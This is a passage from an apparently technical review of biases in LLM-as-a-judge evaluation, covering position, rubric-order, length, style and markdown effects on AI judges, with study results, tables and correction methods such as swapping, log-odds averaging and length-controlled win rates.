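Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that most of their judges favored the first answer. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds more widely in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. On MT-Bench, each judge compared 30 models' answers to 80 questions with a fixed baseline model's answers, in both orders. On DevBench, a software-development benchmark, the baseline was a human's work.

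They also repeated a sample of requests three times to check that flips weren't just random variation. The table shows how often six of the judges gave their most common verdict when a request was repeated, and how often their verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped.

| Judge | Repetition, MT-Bench | Swap, MT-Bench | Swap, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 82% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 82% | 76% |
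| Llama-3.3-70B | 96% | 80% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 62% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89% | 57% | 23% |

Swapping the order of the answers changed far more verdicts than repeating the same comparison did, so order itself affects the verdict. The direction of the effect varied, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but favored the second answer on DevBench. When the models judged three answers instead of two, GPT-4o's consistency on MT-Bench fell from 76% to 68%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 70% to 34%.

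Judges were less consistent when the answers were close in quality, while prompt length hardly mattered. Shi and colleagues measured closeness by how far a model's win rate against the baseline was from 50%. Part of this relationship comes from the measure itself, because they counted a flipped pair as half a win for each side, so a model with a 95% win rate can have had flips on at most 10% of its pairs. But *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, a 2023 paper they cite, also found fewer conflicting verdicts when the gap between the answers' scores was larger. Brocai and Becker's readability rankings, described earlier, fit this pattern too.

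The layout of the prompt can decide which position a judge favors. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, all cut to about a tenth of the article's length. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs. With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. With the article placed after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the position next to the article. So a developer can't assume that a judge's position bias under one prompt applies to a different prompt.

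### What swapping and averaging do

A simple model shows what a swap can fix. If a judge chooses answer X with probability *p*, the log-odds of X are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Let *d* be the log-odds that the content alone gives X over its rival, and let *b* be a bonus for the first slot. Then

log-odds of X = *d* + *b* when X comes first, and *d* − *b* when X comes second.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds this term to the Bradley-Terry model, where *d* is the difference between two quality scores. The table uses *d* = 0.5, a modest advantage for X.

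| Bonus *b* | X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.011 | 0.503 |

Averaging the two orders removes the first slot's advantage but also shrinks the difference due to content, which almost vanishes when *b* = 5.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities recovers the judge's underlying preference. With *b* = 1.5 the log-odds are 2 and −1, and with *b* = 5 they are 5.5 and −4.5. Both pairs average 0.5. To calculate this average, a developer needs either the judge's probabilities or a great many verdicts. With *b* = 5, the judge picks the second option about once in 250 requests when X comes first and once in 90 when X comes second, so a few dozen verdicts would probably show no difference between the two rates.

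Another option is to discard the flipped pairs. If the two verdicts are independent, X wins the remaining pairs at odds of e^(2*d*) to 1, here 2.7 to 1, regardless of the bonus. But only 32% of pairs remain when *b* = 1.5, and 1.5% when *b* = 5.

The model also explains why close answers produce more flips. A judge that always gives its likelier verdict flips whenever the bonus exceeds the difference in content.

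*BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a similar bonus for three models judging summaries, with negative values favoring the second slot. The bonus was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues found a lean of only 4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger judges tend to have smaller position effects, but Claude Haiku 4.5's effect was very large on one task and small on the other.

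Estimating *b* doesn't require showing every pair twice. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, and the first-named answer comes first each time. If *s* is an answer's quality score, the log-odds of the first-named answers add up to

(*s*ₓ − *s*ᵧ + *b*) + (*s*ᵧ − *s*_z + *b*) + (*s*_z − *s*ₓ + *b*) = 3*b*.

The scores cancel, leaving only the judge's bonus for position. In tests on three benchmarks, Cai and colleagues' estimates of human preferences stayed stable even when only 5% of the comparisons had the reverse order. A method that ignored order became much less accurate. Cai and colleagues' method assumes a judge's bonus is the same for every pair, so a developer should estimate it separately for each task and layout.

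### How counterbalancing can hide a locked judge

Counterbalancing means showing each option equally often in each position. Won, Jang and Kim showed in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (July 2026) that this can make a model that always gives the same letter look balanced.

They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, in Korean, each with two options. Every model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. They then computed a common index of how firmly a model commits,

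index = average over dilemmas of 2 × |*P* − 0.5|,

where *P* is the share of responses that choose a particular option. A model that always chooses the same option scores 1, and one that is evenly split scores 0.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. B stood for each option in half of the requests, so *P* was 0.5, as it would be for a model that found the two options equally good. This is an extreme case of the *b* = 5 row in the table above.

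Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter is the same in both orders. The three models with the lowest index had the most locked dilemmas.

| Model | Locked dilemmas | Index | Locked, reasoning enabled | Index, reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 0.06 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 0.34 | 22% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 0.48 | 17% | 0.67 |

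Across the nine models, the correlation between the locked share and the index was −0.986. Won and colleagues acknowledge that this is mostly arithmetic, because a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the index. Some locks also arise by chance. A model that picked letters at random would have the same most common letter in both orders on 34% of dilemmas. Sonnet's 50% could therefore be due to chance, but the other two figures are unlikely to be.

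The change when reasoning was enabled is better evidence that the low index didn't reflect neutral values. But part of the change came from the interface. With reasoning off, moving Opus from a subscription client to the plain API had already cut its locked share from 61% to 39% and raised its index to 0.66.

These models were choosing between values, not grading answers, so the study doesn't show how often judges lock. But the same arithmetic applies to judges. An averaged win rate of 50% can mean that two policies are equally good or that the judge never really compared them. Counting a flipped pair as a tie, which is common practice, creates the same ambiguity. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the locked share next to the index. For a judge, this means reporting the flip rate and lean next to the win rate.

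### Allowing ties

Zarei and colleagues found that letting a judge call a tie often doesn't by itself reduce its reliance on position, even though the judge no longer has to pick a winner when it can't separate two answers. They counted a disagreement whenever the judge named different winners in the two orders or called a tie in only one. When judges chose the better summary overall, adding the tie option raised disagreement in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. In the layout with the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%.

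Disagreement fell more when judges compared the summaries on four criteria and wrote an analysis of each before choosing. Together, the analysis and the tie option cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, it fell from 82% to 36%.

Most of the new agreement consisted of ties. GPT-4o-mini picked the same winner in both orders 18% of the time before the two changes and 9% of the time afterwards. Every judge picked a consistent winner less often after the changes, in both layouts. The ties may well be right, since the summaries were similar, but the study has no human verdicts to check them against. A developer who needs to find the better answer gains little from a judge that consistently calls a tie.

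### Separate scoring has an order too

A judge that scores one answer at a time can't favor the first answer, which is an advantage over comparison. But when the rubric describes each level, the judge is still picking an item from a list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (February 2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested whether the order of the levels affects the score.

Six open-weight judges carried out 2,816 scoring tasks from four datasets of chatbot answers, stories and summaries. The prompt described the scores from 1 to 5 on separate lines. Xu and colleagues rearranged these lines in ten ways, without changing which description belonged to which score. Five arrangements rotate the ascending list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five rotate the descending list, so each score appears twice in each position. A judge that gives an answer a 4 under every arrangement will choose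 each position in two of the ten requests. So a judge unaffected by the order chooses each position 20% of the time, even if most answers deserve the same score.

On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even, at 20.3% and 21.1%. Across the two datasets with human ratings, the effect of position was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

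Xu and colleagues cancel the preference for a position by averaging the ten scores, a remedy they call balanced permutation. To test whether this also makes the scores more accurate, they compared it with asking ten times in the usual order. Correlation with human ratings rose significantly in 8 of the 12 combinations, by 0.018 to 0.083, and never fell significantly. It tended to rise most for the judges with the strongest position effects.

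Ten random orders did nearly as well as ten balanced ones, and fewer than ten often sufficed. Three balanced orders produced 70% of the gain and five produced 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times produced only 8%.

Some of the gain may come from finer scores rather than from less position bias. These judges gave almost the same whole number each time they saw the same prompt, but averaging over different orders can give a fractional score such as 3.7. As with Wang and colleagues' expected scores, finer scores can follow human ratings more closely even if the judge has no bias. Consistent with this, when Xu and colleagues averaged more random responses, Qwen3.5-9B's correlation on the stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31 with no reduction in its position effect.

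The order of the levels also affected which answer won. On prompts with four candidate answers, averaging over the ten orders gave a different top-scoring answer than the usual order did 15% to 41% of the time. Ties between whole-number scores may explain part of this, since even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position effect, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Even when ties cause the change, best-of-N selection gives the user a different answer.

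Changing the instructions did little to reduce the order effect. Telling the judge to ignore the order weakened it by 1%, and asking for a step-by-step check weakened it by 8%. Two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, weakened it by 34%. Writing the scale's levels as a paragraph instead of a list strengthened it by 21%.

### The order of criteria

When one request asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues had the same judges score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, without explanations, and rotated the criteria in the same way. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and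 the largest gap was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored a story's engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

Averaging over different orders of the criteria significantly improved agreement with people in half of the 12 combinations, by up to 0.09. Random orders again did about as well as balanced ones. A developer can also avoid the problem by asking about each criterion in a separate request, which takes six requests for the stories.

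### The order left in each format

| Format | Order that remains | Ways to cancel or reduce its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which answer comes first; where the source text stands | Two requests per pair, or one if the developer estimates the bonus |
| Separate scoring against a rubric | Score levels; criteria in a joint request | Three to five shuffled requests for most of the gain |
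| Yes/no verification | Which verdict the question names first | Two requests, one with "correct or incorrect" and one with "incorrect or correct" |
| Open critique | Aspects to examine; answers, if there are two | Several critiques in different orders, though nobody can average prose |
| Probability elicitation | Verdict options; answers, if there are two | Two requests, then an average of the log-odds |

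Balancing the order of both lists in a prompt multiplies the number of requests. Five score levels need ten balanced orders and six criteria need twelve, so trying every combination would take 120 requests. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones for each list, so shuffling both at once in a handful of requests is probably enough, although Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

The closest evidence on yes/no verification comes from Xu and colleagues' two-level rubrics. Five of the six judges had a stronger position effect with two levels than with three or five. Gemma-3-27B's average effect was about as large as if it had chosen one position 59% of the time and the other 41%. This suggests the order of "correct" and "incorrect" could matter in a plain question too, but choosing between two described scores isn't quite the same task.

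The evidence on open critique comes from critiques that lead to a verdict. Xu and colleagues' judges wrote feedback before choosing a score level and still showed position effects. In Zarei and colleagues' study, a written analysis without the tie option reduced disagreement in five of eight cases and increased it in the other three. Neither study tested whether order changes which faults a critique reports. For example, a judge might examine the first aspect listed more thoroughly than the last, or find more faults in whichever answer it reads first.

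Probabilities make a position effect easier to correct, because a developer can average the log-odds directly. But they don't prevent the effect, and the model above assumes that the judge's probabilities are accurate enough to use. Norman and colleagues did not test calibration, and none of these studies tested whether a stated probability changes when the answers or verdict options swap positions.

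## Do length and style sway comparisons more than separate scores?

Separate scoring removes the effect of answer order, and it may also make a judge less swayed by style, since a confident tone or a long explanation stands out most next to a plainer answer. In 2025, Tripathi and colleagues tested this by changing how answers sounded without changing what they claimed.

### Rewriting the losing answer

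Their main experiment used six models' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. Each judge first compared two answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, more "prolix" or more flattering, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any mistakes, and the judge compared the pair again. One question asks how many people got on a bus at the terminal. The correct number is 38, but the losing answer gave 15. o3-mini kept the 15 in its rewrites, calling it "indisputable" in the assertive version and reaching it "upon meticulous examination of the conditions delineated" in the prolix one.

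The judges were four open models. They compared answers in both orders, with ties allowed, and also scored answers separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how often, in percent, the rewritten answer became the winner, first with separate scores and then with comparisons.

| Judge | Assertive | Prolix | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5, 33.3 | 8.0, 31.0 | 10.5, 34.0 |
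| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0, 42.5 | 12.0, 39.0 | 7.5, 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0, 41.0 | 9.0, 35.5 | 10.5, 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5, 25.5 | 8.0, 35.2 | 10.2, 36.0 |

On average, comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and separate scores in about 9%. The large judges were no more consistent than the small ones.

The three rewrites are very different, yet each flipped almost the same share of comparisons (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%). This makes it hard to rule out explanations that apply to all three. Some verdicts may have been so close that any rewording would have changed them, and o3-mini may have improved the prose of much weaker models. The study didn't include a neutral paraphrase, which would have shown how many flips had nothing to do with tone. The prolix rewrite doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the instructions asked for dense, expert-sounding language.

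The other dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 questions, each with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three rules, then restyled them. The prompt told the judges to assess only the formatting and to ignore length. In comparisons, assertiveness swayed the large judges most often, and prolixity often swayed the small ones. These are the equal-quality pairs mentioned earlier, on which separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time and comparisons tied only 2% to 7% of the time.

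### Steadier scores or coarser ones?

Those tie rates suggest a more mundane explanation for the gap between 35% and 9%. Scores that tie on most pairs can't flip often, however much style affects the judge. Tripathi and colleagues also don't explain how they counted MT-Bench pairs that started with tied scores and so had no losing answer to rewrite. They describe each score as an average weighted by token probabilities, and such averages should almost never be exactly equal. Either the researchers rounded the scores or the judges were nearly certain of every one.

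Other studies show that separate scores can hide a preference that the judge still has. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), one judge of recorded speech gave identical scores to a recording and a copy that was 6 decibels louder, yet preferred the louder copy when it heard both. Separate scores can also hide real differences. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), judges had to say which of two replies made better use of a user's history. Separate scores put the right reply ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9% and put the wrong one ahead in about 1%, while comparisons were right 89.0% of the time. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), scores from 0 to 10 barely differed between two sides even when one had 55% to 65% of the wins in comparisons.

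Tripathi and colleagues' leaderboard experiment also raises doubts about the separate scores. When they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed sharply when judges compared answers but moved less when judges scored them separately. However, the original ranking from separate scores had put GPT-4 among the bottom three of six models, along with LLaMA-13B, so the ranking's stability doesn't mean it was right.

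Their test with lowered quality is more convincing. GPT-4 wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules, then wrote assertive versions of them. A judge was right only if it ranked the answer that followed the rules higher, so a tie counted as a mistake. Without the assertive tone, both formats were accurate, especially when the answer broke several rules. With it, comparisons became much less accurate when the answer broke one or two rules, while separate scores stayed about as accurate as before.

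Coarse scores can't explain this result. Rounding can turn a difference into a tie, but it can't reverse the order. If a judge's ratings, including a bonus for tone, are 5.6 for the answer that follows the rules and 4.9 for the assertive one, they round to 6 and 5. Whenever the right answer has the higher rounded score, it also has the higher unrounded rating, so a comparison based on the same ratings would be right on every pair that the separate scores ranked correctly. Since comparisons did worse, the judge must have given tone more weight relative to a broken rule when it saw both answers together.

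The test doesn't show what happens when the responses differ in quality by less than a broken rule. A judge whose scores ignore a confident tone might also ignore a slightly better argument. The results cover only assertiveness and the two large judges. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models, partly because of their strong position effects, and didn't test judges that explain their reasoning before giving a verdict.

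### The comparative trap

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) largely avoided the problem of ties. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. Their separate scores were averages weighted by token probabilities, so scoring couldn't gain an advantage from ties. They also tested the judges on 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, but with plain scores. The table gives accuracy in percent.

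| Judge | LLMBar, separate | LLMBar, comparison | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Separate scoring did better on the misleading pairs, and comparison did better on the ordinary ones. Ties may explain some of the difference on MT-Bench, but comparison also did better on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench (95.8% against 88.5% for GPT-4), where the separate scores were again weighted averages. So the better format depends on the kind of pair, even when the scores are fine-grained. Comparison's disadvantage on misleading pairs was also much smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

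One LLMBar instruction asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer lists applications from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two, it preferred the list for its breadth, but when it analyzed the list alone, it noted that the instruction called for a single example. Judges often describe such a flaw correctly and still choose the worse answer. Jeong and colleagues found this in 64 of the 100 wrong comparisons whose explanations they read.

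Their remedy, PrePair, has the judge analyze each answer in its own request, then read both answers and both analyses and choose. They report an average relative gain of 24.48% on LLMBar. The average gain is about 11 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for GPT-4o to 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. (Another table in the paper gives a higher starting accuracy for Llama, which would reduce its gain to 9 points.) The improvement seems to come from keeping the answers apart during analysis. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 54% with PrePair, but 38% when it wrote similar analyses with both answers in view. PrePair takes three requests per pair instead of one, though a developer can reuse an answer's analysis in later comparisons. On MT-Bench, it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about 3 points.

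### Joint and separate evaluation in people

Jeong and colleagues explain the trap by analogy with human choice. An interviewer comparing two engineers may pick the more fluent speaker over the one with better technical skills. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies from the 1970s as evidence that people who compare options directly often focus on superficial features. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the same studies show that people simplify complex tasks and use evidence badly when distracted. Neither of those two findings is about how seeing options together differs from seeing each one alone.

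Psychologists call judging options side by side joint evaluation and judging them one at a time separate evaluation. In a classic study, appearance mattered more in separate evaluation. In 1996, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a secondhand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. A torn cover looks bad without any comparison, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number of entries mattered mainly to people who saw both dictionaries.

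Hsee argues that seeing options together gives more weight to features that are hard to judge in isolation, whether those features are important or trivial. This account fits the AI results better than the claim that comparison favors superficial features. A judge can spot a broken formatting rule in a single answer, so a second answer adds little except a contrast in tone. On ordinary pairs, the second answer may help the judge see what the first one lacks. But this is only an analogy, and the experiments with AI judges don't test it directly.

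### Separating markdown, length and position

Another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, by Soumik (April 2026), tested nine ways to make comparisons fairer, including swapping the order of the answers, adding a rubric, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and combining all three. It measured the effects of formatting, length and position individually, but it had no separate scores, so it can't show whether scoring answers separately would have helped.

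To test formatting, Soumik presented the same content in markdown (headings, bullets and bold text) and in plain prose, in both orders. To test length, 50 pairs compared a short answer with an expanded version meant to add no new facts, and 25 pairs compared a full answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. A judge biased toward length will prefer the longer answer in both sets, while one that judges by content will prefer it only in the second. The bias scores below are the share of verdicts for one version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

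| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter, no new facts | Full answer preferred to cut copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

The markdown effect was the largest for every judge except Llama. This could be because markdown is easier to read, so two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the gap is wide. The length pairs are less clean, because 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers came out shorter than the originals. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length.

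Huo and colleagues also separated length from content. Adding silence to a recording or repeating the speech didn't make AI judges prefer it, but they chose a wordier sentence with the same meaning 71% of the time, compared with 55% for human listeners. So the AI judges were responding to richer wording rather than duration.

In Soumik's test, position bias never exceeded 0.04, but the two answers were identical, so a judge could easily recognize a tie. On real MT-Bench pairs, counting a tie whenever swapping the answers changed the verdict raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's tie rate from 3% to 14%, so position still affected its verdicts.

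Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's markdown bias from 0.68 to 0.49, but no method reliably reduced the preference for length. The combined method moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.28, perhaps because its rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning. The same method raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. A method can increase both length bias and agreement with people because people often choose longer answers too, as they did in PRIMEAPE.

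Telling a judge to ignore presentation can make it miss real differences in quality, according to Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. When two answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time. Strict instructions stopped judges from choosing worse answers because of their citations, and accuracy on clear errors stayed at 93% or more. But the judges also began to declare ties when the plain answer gave a more complete chain of evidence, a difference that human annotators could see. Failing to separate answers of different quality is also the main weakness of coarse scores. Removing the citations in one request and comparing what remained in another worked better. The judges then chose the better plain answer at least 96.5% of the time.

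### Correcting win rates for length

Developers can also correct for length after the judging is done. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, where the baseline answers to all 805 instructions come from GPT-4 Turbo. The uncorrected win rate was easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own usual answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

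Their correction fits a formula to the judge's verdicts:

chance that the model wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*M* + *L* + *I*))).

*M* is the model's advantage over the baseline, *I* adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, and *L* is the effect of length:

*L* = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference).

The program estimates φ for each model. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets *L* to 0 and averages the predicted chances of winning over all instructions.

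Suppose *M* + *I* is −0.4 for some instruction, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation. Then *L* is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted chance of a win is 55%. Setting *L* to 0 lowers that chance to 40%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, normal and detailed versions. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the correction improves rankings overall, but it can be unfair to an individual model. If a model writes longer answers only when a question needs them, and wins because they are more useful, the correction may remove those wins because it can't distinguish useful detail from padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes developers want to compare answers as if they were equally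 long.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction also needs each model to give some long and some short answers, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. The correction doesn't stop all manipulation either. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length still made one model's corrected win rate vary between 23% and 29%.

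Controlling length before judging avoids this regression. Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words in each summary and ask the model to revise it until it was close to the target length. The longer summary's share of wins, excluding ties, fell from 74% to 57%, while the average length gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. Matching lengths makes sense for summaries with a word limit, but less so for questions that need answers of different lengths. Any correction may also be becoming less necessary, since Norman and colleagues measured very small length effects in recent judges.

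### Rubrics, yes/no verdicts and critiques

A rubric can make a judge harder to mislead when it compares answers. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote criteria for each question before comparing the LLMBar answers, its accuracy rose from 36% to 54%, and adding PrePair raised it to 58%. When answers are scored separately with a checklist, the effect of length depends partly on the checklist. A checklist that rewards every extra item favors long answers, as in the clinical experiments described earlier, while a penalty for verbosity favors shorter ones.

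There is little direct evidence on how length or style affects yes/no verdicts. These verdicts are the coarsest kind of separate score, so length or style should change them only when an answer is near the pass mark. If ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a style bonus of 0.3 would change about 3% of verdicts. A policy whose answers were mostly borderline could gain much more.

Critiques don't reliably reveal these effects. Huo and colleagues found that judges' explanations rarely mentioned the change that had altered the verdict. One judge never used words such as "loud" or "quiet" in its explanations, even though loudness affected its judgments. Zhao and colleagues' judges did mention citations in nearly every explanation for choosing an answer that had them, but they often described the answer as better supported or easier to verify. Someone who read only the critique could easily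 think the judge had assessed the evidence when it had responded to the presentation.

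## How much depends on the judge model?

Sceptics think format problems come mostly from weak judges, and some results so far support this view. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the misleading LLMBar answers far more often than GPT-4o did, and asking for an explanation and a fix changed newer models' verdicts much less than GPT-4o's.

### The case for a better judge

The eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* fit this view. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive MiniMax releases. On LLMBar, the more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate. The smallest Qwen3 model flipped on 32.0% of pairs, and the MiniMax models on 11.7% to 14.7%. A score for verbosity bias, measured by adding harmless padding to an answer, fell from 0.547 to about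 0.13.

Eight judges from two families, tested on one dataset, can't establish a general rule. The newest release, MiniMax-M2.7, had the highest flip rate of the four MiniMax models, 14.7%, so a developer who uses it still has to ask in both orders. Upgrading didn't reliably improve accuracy either. The study tested six steps from one model to the next on three datasets each, and only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a statistically significant gain, on two of the three datasets.

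In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 open models as judges under 15 protocols, such as explaining before choosing, writing criteria first or staging a debate, and compared the verdicts with human choices on 1,030 pairs. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 50.3% to 84.2%, while the protocols' ranged only from 60.8% to 67.9%. The judges' ranking under the simplest protocol had a 0.983 correlation with their ranking by average accuracy.

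But much of that 34-point range comes from models with near-chance accuracy, which nobody would choose as judges. The five best judges were within 5.7 points of each other, a smaller gap than the 7.1 points between the best and worst protocols. The protocol affected good judges too. GPT-4o was right 85.7% of the time with the simplest prompt and 81.1% with AlpacaEval's. All 15 protocols end in a choice between two answers, so the study can't show how much the ranking of judges would change if they gave scores or probabilities instead.

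Judges that reason before answering may be harder to sway. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off. They swapped the order of the answers, told the judge that 90% of people preferred one of them, or added irrelevant facts, such as that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter. Across six such tests, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without. When another model had padded the worse answer, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%.

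Reasoning also raised this model's accuracy by 10.5 points while using less than twice the computation. But on safety questions, a rubric without reasoning did better than reasoning without a rubric (95.3% against 87.7%). The result supports the sceptic only if reasoning counts as part of the judge, because the model was the same in both modes. Merely asking for a sentence or two of reasons did not help the reliable judges in PRIMEAPE.

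### 541,000 judgments with one template

Norman and colleagues ran the largest of these studies in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges made by nine providers, using pairs from MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

The results for the best judges support the sceptic. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 3.8% and 3.5% of their MT-Bench verdicts when the answers swapped places, and even fewer on the harder JudgeBench (2.2% and 2.0%). Most judges changed more of their verdicts on the harder questions, with GPT-4o-mini's rate rising from 12.7% to 38.0%.

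Like Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable but biased judgments. It scored 0.988 out of 1 for repeatability but leaned 12.5 points toward one position. Newer models didn't always lean less. GPT-5.4 leaned 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the older GPT-4o.

All 21 judges had a verbosity bias below 0.011, measured as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length. This is surprisingly close to zero, since people often prefer longer answers and a judge that agrees with them should too. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.0025, yet in Soumik's test it clearly preferred expanded answers meant to add no new facts, so whether a judge shows verbosity bias can apparently depend on the test.

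Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement with people flatters a judge. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of this one. If A, B and tie were equally common, chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be 0.77. Their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges failing to recognise ties.

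The ranking of judges depended heavily on the benchmark. In the full results, Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, although the abstract gives the largest move as 14. MT-Bench exaggerates such moves because its kappas are close together (0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench). MT-Bench also measures agreement with people's preferences, while JudgeBench measures whether the judge finds the correct answer. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks, so a recommendation of any other judge needs to specify the task.

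Every judge received the same comparison template, with built-in reasoning suppressed. Using one template makes the judges easy to compare and shows that a format can work well with one judge and badly with another. But it can't show how much the format matters, because the format never changed. A 12-point lean could come from the judge, the template or the combination. In Zarei and colleagues' summaries, moving the article reversed DeepSeek's preferred position.

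### The same answers, rated and ranked

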